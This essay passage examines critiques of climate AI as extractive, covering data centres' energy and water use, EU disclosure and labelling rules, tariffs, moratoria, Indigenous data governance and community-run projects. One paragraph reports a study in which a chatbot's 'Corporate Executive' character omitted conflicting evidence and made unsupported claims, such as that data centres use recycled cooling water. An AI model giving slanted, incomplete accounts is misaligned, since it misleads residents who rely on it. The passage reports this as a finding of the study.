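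Critics can consistently object both that companies take people's data and that models leave people out if they believe people should decide what others record about them and how others use it. On that view, a village can demand better flood data and still refuse to publish a map of its sacred sites. Indigenous groups often claim this right as governments, not just as users of data, which may be one reason to treat their case separately. *Indigenous Environmental Data Justice* (2025) presents a related but distinct framework based on principles and practices that Indigenous communities have developed.

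### Broader critiques of the AI industry

In *Extractive AI*, Hogan and Lepage-Richer argue that all AI models intensify extractivism wherever people use them. They trace this to AI's deep ties with mining and fossil fuels, and to the capitalist system they all operate in. They don't believe efficiency targets, emissions reports or "frugal AI" can solve the problem, because AI companies set the political agenda and are entangled with the energy, property and military industries. The rapid growth in data centres' electricity use shows that efficiency does have limits, and Microsoft's partnership with ExxonMobil is good evidence of ties between AI and oil.

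Hogan and Lepage-Richer's figures are less convincing. They say data centres consume 1 to 4 per cent of global energy supplies, but in 2025 data centres used only about 0.4 per cent of the world's final energy and about 1.5 per cent of its electricity. They also say training GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, required 700,000 litres of fresh water. That is about as much as 12 residents of Cerrillos use in a year. Newer models need far more computing, but the figure for GPT-3 is poor evidence that AI drains lakes and rivers.

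Benedetta Brevini, who studies the political economy of communication, takes a more systematic approach. In *Between Power and Nature*, Brevini (2026) asks who owns AI's infrastructure, how companies and governments influence each other, how the industry organises work, and how AI reflects and justifies existing inequalities. A fifth question, about the environment, covers mining, energy use and waste. Brevini says that most research looks at one footprint at a time and misses the system as a whole. Huang and colleagues also found that very few studies connect mining, chipmaking, data centres and waste.

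But some of Brevini's figures are poor evidence for the argument. Brevini cites a forecast that the EU's demand for lithium will rise by 3,500 per cent by 2050, but that forecast is mainly about batteries. Brevini also writes that training a common language model can emit more than 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. The 2019 estimate behind that figure was for an automated search through many possible model designs, and Google's engineers later calculated that the search had emitted only about 3 tonnes.

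Larry Lohmann, a researcher at the British solidarity organisation The Corner House, argues in a bianet interview, *Larry Lohmann*, that industry depends on "abstract energy". People once used a wood fire to cook, a stream to turn a mill and the sun to dry crops, and none of these could replace the others. Factories needed interchangeable energy, so companies and states took control of many different landscapes to supply it. Lohmann calls AI "machine colonialism" because it continues this process, and he doesn't think wind or solar power changes it.

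Evidence from Ireland gives this argument some support. Brodie and colleagues report that data centres used 14 per cent of the country's grid capacity in 2021, compared with 12 per cent for all rural homes. Amazon's cloud business had bought power from four Irish wind farms, including Meenbog in Donegal, where there was a catastrophic peat landslide in 2020. Generating renewable power for data centres can therefore damage land far from the computers. But hospitals and trains use the same interchangeable electricity, so Lohmann's theory is an objection to industrial society more than to AI. Lohmann would probably agree, since he says that nothing essential has changed since the 19th century.

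Lohmann's argument about labour comes from Karl Marx, who called machines "dead labour" because they contain the results of past work. Lohmann says that AI can't replace living workers, since capital needs both kinds of labour. Instead, companies use AI to speed up and control people's work, and they rely on badly paid data workers in countries such as Kenya, India and Madagascar. The point about data workers is well documented. The claim that AI can never replace living workers depends on accepting Marx's theory of value. (Lohmann also repeats the figure for water in Cerrillos that Hao has since corrected.)

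Stein is more interested in three habits of thought behind "AI for climate": believing that people stand apart from the rest of nature (human exceptionalism), expecting technology to fix political problems (technosolutionism), and treating one way of knowing as valid everywhere (epistemic universalism). Unlike Hogan and Lepage-Richer, Stein thinks AI could either reinforce extractive relations or help to repair them. The objection to epistemic universalism is stronger for some measurements than for others. A millimetre of rain is the same in Norway and Kenya, but a score that ranks communities by risk depends on what its designers thought people had to lose.

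Schütze (2024), in *The impacts of AI futurism*, argues, much as Stein does, that the ideology behind AI leaves society overly fixated on AI and technological progress. Efficient data centres would not be enough to answer this objection, because officials may be diverting time and money to AI from simpler measures such as flood walls or home insulation.

### How much mining and power climate AI is responsible for

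The simplest reply to these critics is that climate models use very little of the computing that drives demand for mining and power. Training WeatherNext 3, one of the largest AI weather models, and running it for a year would take roughly 355 megawatt-hours. AI-focused data centres used about 150 terawatt-hours in 2025, so a thousand models of that size would account for about a quarter of 1 per cent of the total. Closing every climate project would barely reduce demand for copper and gallium.

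Critics can accept this and still object that climate AI helps to justify the rest of the industry. *Decolonial AI as Disenclosure* (2024) lists the portrayal of AI as a solution to climate change among AI's ecological harms, alongside the resources it uses. If officials approved 1 per cent of AI-focused data centres only because this idea persuaded them, those data centres would use 1.5 terawatt-hours a year, over four times as much as the thousand weather models.

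This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it and some evidence against it. Lohmann told bianet that technology leaders used to rely on promises of net zero and carbon offsets for legitimacy, but now tend to skip them. If he is right, the largest building boom in the industry's history is going ahead with less green publicity than before. The American ballot measures of November 2026 also went heavily against data centres, so any climate claims voters had heard didn't persuade them. Such claims may matter more in Europe, or to employees and investors.

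### What people lose when someone copies their data

Copying a village's rainfall records, unlike pumping its groundwater, does not leave the village with less. The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti showed in 2020 that society can gain a great deal from sharing data widely, because any number of people can use the same data at once. A rule that treated every copy as theft could stop a weather service from warning people about floods.

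But copying data can cost people money even if they keep the original. Suppose a trader uses satellite images to predict a poor maize harvest and buys 10 tonnes from a farmer at 200 dollars a tonne, before news of the shortage raises the price to 260. The farmer still has the data about her own field, but she has lost 600 dollars because she didn't know about the shortage when she sold. Jones and Tonetti also found that companies may hoard data to protect themselves from competitors, which wastes much of the benefit of sharing.

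Data can also expose people to force. In the chapter by Brodie and colleagues, Monika Halkort describes how NATO and the EU's border agency, Frontex, police the Mediterranean with satellites, radar and underwater sonar. Scientists use similar instruments to study the ocean there. People have adapted some border technology to protect endangered species, while thousands of migrants have died in the same waters. Machen and Pearce say that digital monitoring can help Indigenous communities by making their relationship with their territory more visible, but that it can also help others commit violence against them.

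Communities and activists collect and use environmental data too. Pendergrass's essay on the political uses of Earth system science discusses how people track methane and air pollution. Code Green Asia describes cheap sensor kits that volunteers can use to gather their own data. So the main question about a climate dataset is who can use it and what they can do to the people it describes. The word "extraction" tends to draw attention to how data is collected, but the trader and the border agency do harm later, when they use it.

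### Whether a company's motives matter

Nost and Colven's findings about surveillance, greenwashing and products for sale concern motives, and a selfish motive can produce a useful result. But motives help predict what a company will do when its interests change. This matters to researchers who rely on a free service, as users of Microsoft's Planetary Computer Hub did.

Estimates of AI's benefits also depend on how companies will use it. Atmos' *AI is making the climate crisis worse* points out that the savings projected by Stern and colleagues assume that AI will serve the public rather than support more extraction.

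The philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued in *Exploitation* (1996) that a deal can benefit both sides and still be exploitative if one side pays far more than it would in a competitive market. Suppose a ministry pays 2 million dollars a year for drought forecasts that save farmers 10 million, and several competing suppliers would have charged 500,000. The country gains 8 million dollars, but the company has taken 1.5 million more than a fair price. Replying that the forecasts are useful does not answer the complaint about price. To support that complaint, however, critics of climate AI would need to see the contract and know what other suppliers would charge, and they rarely have this information.

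### Whether "extraction" explains too much

Riofrancos asks what lies at the core of "extractivism", a question that is especially hard to answer for AI. If every use of metal, data or public money counts as extraction, then a bakery is extractive when it buys an oven, keeps a list of customers and sells bread to a publicly funded school.

Hogan and Lepage-Richer's claim that all AI intensifies extractivism doesn't help people choose between projects. By that standard, the satellite alerts in Peru and the carbon plantation in Sierra Leone are both extractive because both use computers, even though the alerts helped villagers protect their forest and the plantation took residents' farmland.

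Critics could reply that a narrow definition lets companies escape blame. A mining company can say that it only sells copper, a chip designer that it only buys parts, and a cloud company that it only rents out computers. Brevini therefore insists on starting with the whole supply chain. This is a good reason to study the stages together, but researchers who give them all one name still have to show how much the last buyer contributed to the damage at the first mine.

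More specific terms would help. Brevini recommends a framework by the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool, who distinguishes four ways climate policies can harm people. Neither Brevini nor Sovacool has applied it to the cases below, but it fits them fairly well.

| Process | Meaning | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Enclosure | Private owners take over public resources or roles | A weather service gives up its own forecasts and rents a company's |
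| Exclusion | Decision-makers shut people out | Cerrillos residents have no environmental assessment of Google's new plan |
| Encroachment | A project damages the environment or moves pollution elsewhere | xAI's gas turbines in Southaven |
| Entrenchment | Existing inequality gets worse | Relief money follows property values instead of need |

Each of these makes a falsifiable claim. The gas turbines, for example, clearly pollute the air in Southaven, but they are not climate AI.

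### Critics who accuse other critics

Some of the harshest criticism of this literature comes from people who share its politics. In *Your Artificial Future is Repulsive*, Dryer (2024) says that researchers in "critical AI", the academic study of AI's social harms, are rapidly taking over phrases such as "environmental justice" and "water justice". Dryer argues that many of their projects avoid the subjects of imperialism and settler colonialism, in which newcomers permanently take Indigenous land. According to Dryer, these projects instead offer audits of algorithms as solutions, which helps to expand the technology the researchers criticise.

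Two works seem to fit Dryer's charge, though Dryer doesn't name them when making it. *Algorithms as Social-Ecological-Technological Systems* (2023) applies environmental justice to auditing algorithms. AI Now Institute's *From Tech to Justice* proposes environmental justice as "a new term to be incorporated into critical AI discourse", although activists had been using it for decades. But AI Now also describes environmental justice as an anticolonial movement led by Indigenous people, Black people and other people of colour, so it keeps at least some of the politics.

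Dryer is right that an audit can't decide whether a project should exist. An auditor might find that a program for choosing data-centre sites treats two neighbourhoods equally, even though the residents of both want no data centre. A researcher can also build a career writing about "water justice" without helping anyone keep their water.

However, the environmental justice movement has used numbers with great success. Dryer praises *Toxic Wastes and Race in the United States*, a largely statistical 1987 report by the Commission for Racial Justice that documented how hazardous waste disproportionately affected Black, Hispanic, Indigenous and other minority communities. The difference is that a civil rights organisation chose the question and used the answer in its own campaign. By that standard, an audit's quality matters less than whether the people affected asked for it.

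### Claims that researchers could check

Several of the critics' claims are factual, and researchers could test them with records that already exist or that governments could require.

| Claim | Evidence to collect | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Climate AI helps companies get data centres approved | Planning decisions on similar projects, with and without climate arguments | Officials approve both at the same rate |
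| AI companies exploit disasters | Prices, competition and data access in contracts before and after floods and fires | Terms for the public stay the same or improve |
| Climate AI makes inequality worse | Forecast errors and relief payments in rich and poor areas, before and after adoption | The gap narrows |
| Companies take data without a fair return | Consent, access to results and income from the data | Communities agreed, can use the results and share the income |
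| Companies run climate projects mainly for publicity | Funding and results five years after the announcement | Most projects still run and independent studies find benefits |

Inequality is probably the easiest to test. Weather services already keep forecasts and station readings, so a researcher could compare forecast errors in Kenya and Germany before and after a service adopted an AI model. But poor areas have fewer stations, so a country may need new instruments before anyone can tell whether its forecasts have improved.

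It is harder to test whether the climate argument helps data centres win approval, because developers choose when to make it. They may make it mainly where they expect opposition, which would make it look less effective than it is. Researchers could avoid this problem by showing officials or residents the same imaginary proposal with and without a paragraph about climate benefits, and comparing their decisions.

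No such study could settle Lohmann's objection to interchangeable energy or Stein's objection to human exceptionalism, because both are partly about how people ought to live. A reader could still accept them if every climate project in the table turned out well, and could reject them without any new data.

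## Remedies and what is known of their effects

People can disagree about whether climate AI is extractive and still support rules against particular harms, such as secret water use or higher electricity bills. Governments and communities have tried several remedies, but few have been in force long enough to measure their effects.

### Disclosure of energy and water use

The European Union has some of the most detailed disclosure rules. Operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must report every year by 15 May, according to *Energy Efficiency Directive*, a guide from the European industry association EUDCA. Disclosure can save energy and water only indirectly, by helping officials plan and by letting customers and neighbours put pressure on wasteful operators. This requires figures that are complete and public, and so far they are neither.

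IIR's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres* reports that about 770 data centres took part in the first round of reporting, roughly 36 per cent of those that should have. The 87 per cent figure is probably too high, because wasteful operators have more reason not to report and companies can count renewable certificates. In the Netherlands, 104 sites reported in 2025, 24 more than the year before. But 27 per cent of them, with almost half the floor space, left out their energy use, according to the industry research firm Uptime Institute's *Incomplete data threatens effectiveness of EED* (2025).

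Residents can't look up a particular site because the regulation requires governments to keep everything a site submits confidential (Inside Energy & Environment, *New Sustainability Reporting Requirements for Data Centers in the EU*, 2024). The European Commission publishes only combined figures. *How Big Tech Lobbied the EU to Hide Data Centers' Environmental Toll* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) reports that Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope drafted the secrecy clause. A former president of Belgium's Constitutional Court told Investigate Europe that the clause clearly violates the EU's transparency rules and an international treaty on environmental information (*How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*). Microsoft says it supports more openness "while protecting confidential business information" (Irish Examiner, *US tech firms successfully lobbied EU to hide environmental toll*).

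Nearly two-thirds of eligible sites failed to report even though the confidentiality clause was already in force. The clause might encourage operators to report honestly, since competitors can't read the results, but Google has published water figures for its own sites for years, so annual water use is probably not a vital secret.

On 21 September 2026 the Commission adopted a rating scheme that would make some results public. Parliament and the Council then had two months to object, according to Telecompaper's *EU approves data centre energy labelling scheme*. Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026) describes the July draft, which gives each site one grade from A to G for energy (PUE) and another for water (WUE). A PUE of 1.15 or less gets an A, and one above 1.90 gets a G. A WUE of 0.1 litres per kilowatt-hour or less gets an A, and one above 1 litre gets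 a G. The first labels are due by 15 August 2027.

With a WUE of 1, the hypothetical site with 100 megawatts of computing load would narrowly avoid a G for water. Air cooling would probably raise its water grade to an A but worsen its PUE. The label would show both changes, but not how efficient the computers are. Uptime Institute's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) criticised this omission in an earlier draft. An owner who installed more efficient chips could therefore get a worse energy grade.

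The technology industry association CCIA makes a different complaint in *EU’s First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities* (Peters, 2026). Geography does matter, since a site in Seville needs more cooling than one in Stockholm. It matters even more for water, because a poorly graded site beside a large river may do less harm than a B-rated one above a shrinking aquifer.

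Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document their models' known or estimated energy consumption and give the figures to regulators on request. Developers don't have to publish the figures, and most open-source models are exempt, so the requirement does little to help researchers who want to know how much energy an AI agent uses.

American states have regulated data centres' water use unevenly. In 2025 Minnesota passed a law that requires companies planning very water-intensive data centres to consult the state before applying for a water permit. That October, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required data centres to tell their water suppliers how much they expected to use.

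### Electricity tariffs for data centres

A tariff for very large customers is meant to keep a utility's other customers from paying for power lines built for a data centre that then uses less power than it promised. The developer signs a long contract, provides a financial guarantee and pays for most of the capacity it requested, whether or not it uses it. If a developer requests 500 megawatts, uses only 300 and must pay for at least 85 per cent of its request, it pays for 425 megawatts, and other customers may have to cover the cost of 75 megawatts instead of 200.

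In July 2025, Ohio regulators approved a tariff for new data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio. Those above 25 megawatts must pay for at least 85 per cent of the electricity they say they need, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. Developers' requests then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. This is good evidence that the tariff deterred speculative requests, which make the grid harder to plan. The drop doesn't show that household bills fell or that data centres used less electricity, and some of the projects may have moved to other states.

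A 2025 Texas law requires developers to say whether they have made similar requests elsewhere and lets the grid operator cut off some large new users in an emergency. The queue still passed 230 gigawatts in January 2026, but regulators had not finished writing the detailed rules, so it is too early to call the law a failure.

Oregon and Virginia have also created separate rates for very large users. These rates can recover the cost of a substation fairly well, but they can't prevent a regional shortage of power plants from raising prices in auctions like PJM's. Strict terms could also encourage developers to burn gas on their own sites, as xAI did in Southaven, which would reduce the burden on other customers' electricity bills but pollute the air that neighbours breathe.

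### Siting conditions and community agreements

Many local governments let developers build data centres in industrial zones without a public hearing. Loudoun County, Virginia, ended this practice in March 2025, so each new proposal there needs the county board's approval. Officials can attach conditions, such as a noise limit, but these are only useful if somebody measures compliance, and new conditions are harder to apply to sites the county has already approved.

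In a community benefit agreement, a developer promises money, jobs or environmental protection in a contract with local groups or the local government. Payments can sound more generous than they are, since ten million dollars is a large sum for a small town but at most a quarter of 1 per cent of the cost of a 100-megawatt AI data centre. The agreements at the Ok Tedi mine have given villages 21 per cent of the shares, so they benefit if the mine does well. There is little systematic evidence about agreements for data centres. Residents can't bargain well if they don't know how much water a site will use or how much tax it will pay.

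Pačes-Wiles, Alvarez and colleagues (2026), in *EJAI*, tested an AI tool meant to help residents prepare for such disputes. It combines a map of American data centres and county statistics with a chatbot that cites its sources and lists missing evidence. Users can also ask two characters, an Environmental Advocate and a Corporate Executive, to debate the same documents.

The researchers first put 21 questions to the tool. One AI judge rated 98.4 per cent of the tool's 128 factual claims as supported by the retrieved documents, and a stricter one rated 90.6 per cent as supported. When the researchers removed evidence that an answer needed, the tool acknowledged the gap in 32 of 33 cases. The characters were less reliable. The Corporate Executive answered only 23 of 27 parts of the questions, leaving out evidence that conflicted with its role, and made 14 of the characters' 20 unsupported claims.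 One of these was that data centres cool their equipment with recycled water.

Fifteen people then prepared for an imaginary town hall meeting. Each spent eight minutes with a map and documents, eight with an ordinary chatbot added, and eight with the full tool. Participants checked information 21 times with the full tool, 12 times with the chatbot, and 5 times with only the map and documents. But they drew on local knowledge, such as residents' testimony, less often with the full tool. Some trusted the map's statistics because they looked official, and one participant called the characters "stock character[s]".

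The results on checking sources are encouraging, but the participants were not defending their own homes, and the study was too small to show which feature was responsible for them. The tool's library also held 77 corporate reports and only 44 public comments. Many participants asked for site-level water use, effects on the grid or tax terms, which no chatbot can supply if companies keep them secret.

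### Whether moratoria cut electricity use or move it

Pačes-Wiles and colleagues list several recent moratoria in North Carolina. Raleigh's council voted 7 to 1 in October 2026 for a six-month pause on certain large data centres. Durham County adopted a nine-month pause and Orange County a one-year pause, while Charlotte extended its pause to as late as October 2027. Like New York's statewide pause, these are too recent to show much about electricity use, but older restrictions abroad offer some evidence.

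Around 2021, Ireland's grid operator effectively stopped connecting new data centres in the Dublin area. According to official statistics, data centres' share of the country's metered electricity still rose from 14 per cent in 2021 to 22 per cent in 2024, largely because sites with existing connections kept adding servers. The share might have risen faster without the restriction. Some developers also turned to the gas network for power. In December 2025 the regulator allowed new connections again, but it requires large data centres to provide enough generation or storage to match their demand.

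Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and began accepting a few efficient ones in 2022. Across the strait in Johor, Malaysia, capacity grew from about 10 megawatts in 2021 to several hundred by 2025. Some of that growth probably moved from Singapore because of the pause, though Johor also has cheaper land and power. Malaysia's grid burns much more coal than Singapore's. At rough figures of 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour in Singapore and 750 in peninsular Malaysia, the same data centre would cause nearly twice as many emissions in Johor.

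A local restriction is especially unlikely to reduce total use when chips are scarce. If a county refuses a data centre, manufacturers can still supply just as many AI servers, and the chips will probably go to another site. A ban across the United States would be harder to avoid, because so many of the world's data centres and power connections are there.

But a county may not be trying to reduce the world's electricity use. If a project moves from an area with a shrinking aquifer to a wet region with clean power, the pause has protected the aquifer and may have helped the climate too.

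### Indigenous data and the CARE principles

Scientists who share data often follow the FAIR principles, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. These principles can help a researcher in Berlin use a forest survey from Borneo, but they don't require the consent of the people who live in the forest. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network of Indigenous researchers and organisations, published the CARE principles in 2019 to address this.

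| Principle | Meaning | Example for a forest map |
|---|---|---|
| Collective benefit | The community should gain from the data | Villagers receive alerts about illegal clearing |
| Authority to control | The community governs its data | Elders decide whether to show sacred sites |
| Responsibility | Users must support the community's own capacity | Researchers train and pay local mappers |
| Ethics | The community's rights and wellbeing come first | Nobody releases a map that could help armed groups |

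The Local Contexts project applies CARE by letting Indigenous communities attach digital labels to collections and datasets. A label can show where knowledge came from, who must give permission, or that the community doesn't want commercial use. The label stays with the record, so a museum visitor or scientist can read it years later. Labels have no legal force by themselves, and a company that copies data to train a model can ignore them. They work best with institutions that want to behave well but don't know the community's rules.

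CARE's principle about collective authority also doesn't settle who speaks for a community. Villagers who make their own maps face this problem when neighbours dispute a boundary.

### Small, community-run climate AI

Some communities go further and help build the AI themselves. The Engine Room, a non-profit that advises social movements on technology, is studying these efforts in a year-long project. Mosso's *Challenging the AI binary with locally grounded initiatives for climate action* describes the group's approach as "neither uncritical hype nor outright refusal". Albornoz and Johnson's *Rethinking AI tools for climate action through frugal and community-centered design* reports that the group's researchers mapped more than 50 initiatives in Latin America, Africa and Asia and interviewed 12 organisations.

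In Sonora, Mexico, the Yaqui community of Vícam wanted to understand who controlled its river's water. Two organisations, Diversa and Técnicas Rudas, held workshops there before designing a dashboard, which combines environmental data with an archive of Mexican water law that people can use in assemblies and court cases. In Kenya, researchers proposed an AI messaging system to the Ogiek, whom the authorities have repeatedly evicted from the Mau Forest in the name of conservation. The Council of Elders considered whether the system might endanger the Ogiek's court cases, and work began only after the council approved.

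Other groups designed for poor connections and little money. The Nsukka Yellow Pepper Project in Nigeria uses solar power and tiny, cheap computers instead of cloud storage. PetaBencana, a disaster-reporting service in Indonesia, uses small AI systems and has people verify the results. Its founder told the researchers that small, carefully chosen datasets are much more accurate than large models. This may be true for reports of flooded streets in Jakarta, but it isn't a general rule, since Google's flood model predicts flooding on rivers without gauges well because it learned from data from thousands of other rivers.

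Community control can also be partial. Brazil's Landless Workers' Movement and its partners built IARAA, a farming chatbot that draws only on a library they chose. It runs on open models such as DeepSeek, which companies trained in large data centres. The movements control the chatbot's sources but depend on others to develop new models.

Albornoz and Johnson report what organisers said about their decisions, but not whether harvests improved or anyone escaped a flood. The projects do show that communities can refuse or redirect a tool before anyone builds it, which directly answers the objection that outsiders decide what the problem is.

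### Four principles for bounded use

A government that uses AI for climate policy has to decide how much influence the results should have. Machen and Pearce fear that AI will narrow the options politicians consider, favour modellers over other experts and the public, and make it harder to hold anyone responsible for a decision.

Suppose a program compares two flood walls. The first protects property worth 100 million dollars but displaces 200 families, and the second protects 70 million dollars' worth and displaces nobody. The first scores higher if the programmer values displacement at less than 150,000 dollars per family, and the second scores higher if the value is above that. Choosing that number is a political decision, and the programmer may make it without anyone noticing.

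Machen and Pearce propose four principles for a "bounded" use of AI:

- Build applications for specific tasks, and treat each as one source of knowledge among many.
- Submit the results to political debate among experts and the public.
- Let both groups discuss the choices inside the system, such as the value of a displacement.
- Give weight to knowledge that is hard to express in numbers.

The third principle is the most useful for the flood walls, because publishing the 150,000-dollar threshold would let residents argue about it. The fourth is harder to apply. If herders distrust a drought forecast that has usually been right, it is unclear from the principle how much their doubts should count. Nobody has tested the four principles as a set, so they are better used as questions for a public meeting than relied on as proven safeguards.

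### Reforming AI's growth or limiting it

Many environmental organisations are still deciding what they think about AI's growth. Low (2026) conducted nine interviews with their staff and analysed eight reports and briefings for *How are environmental non-governmental organizations setting the agenda on artificial intelligence governance?* The first to act included campaign networks, a few national branches of larger organisations, and small groups that combine digital rights with environmental work. Technology staff often led the effort. Their organisations had written or were writing rules for their own use of AI, but few had a public position.

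The reports agree that companies should disclose their use of resources and bring new renewable power onto the grid. They also use "justice" to link digital rights, energy and climate. One proposal would give homes, schools and hospitals priority for electricity over AI work that doesn't directly cut emissions. More than 130 organisations signed a joint statement with 15 demands for an AI summit in Paris.

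None of the interviewees rejected AI entirely, and they differed mainly in emphasis. Some thought adopting AI would strengthen the largest companies and wanted stricter regulation. Others wanted campaigners to learn to use and reshape AI. Low found participants partly through recommendations, and most stressed that they couldn't speak for their organisations, so groups that want to stop AI's growth may be missing. In December 2025, more than 230 American environmental groups called for a national moratorium on new data centres.

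One reason to limit the total power data centres use is that efficiency gains have not reduced it. The EU plans to propose minimum performance standards for data centres in the second quarter of 2027, but it also aims to triple their capacity, according to the European Commission's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026). If computing triples and the average PUE falls from 1.5 to 1.2, electricity use still rises to 2.4 times its present level. A limit on total power works even if nobody can predict the rebound effect. It also needn't restrict climate research much, because a leading weather model can run on a few dozen chips.

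Reformers reply that rules should target pollution, water use and carbon emissions directly instead of limiting computing. A data centre powered by coastal wind may do the same work as one powered by a gas turbine in Southaven while polluting the air much less. Such rules also apply to other sources of damage, such as steelworks and golf courses. The EU already caps emissions from power stations and heavy industry together, so in principle extra demand from data centres raises the price of permits instead of total emissions. A limit on computing could also make it more expensive, and a weather service in Niger would then have to outbid an advertising company unless officials reserved some computing capacity for public use.

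The reformers' argument is convincing where governments enforce such rules, but much weaker where a company can run unpermitted turbines for months and still profit after paying a fine. In such places, a temporary limit on new sites may be the only rule officials can enforce in time.

Governments can also cap the total use of a scarce resource and let companies decide how to use it. Chile stopped granting new rights to the aquifer under Cerrillos in 2019, but Google could still plan three wells there because it had acquired old rights. A cap can protect an aquifer only if it also covers existing rights.
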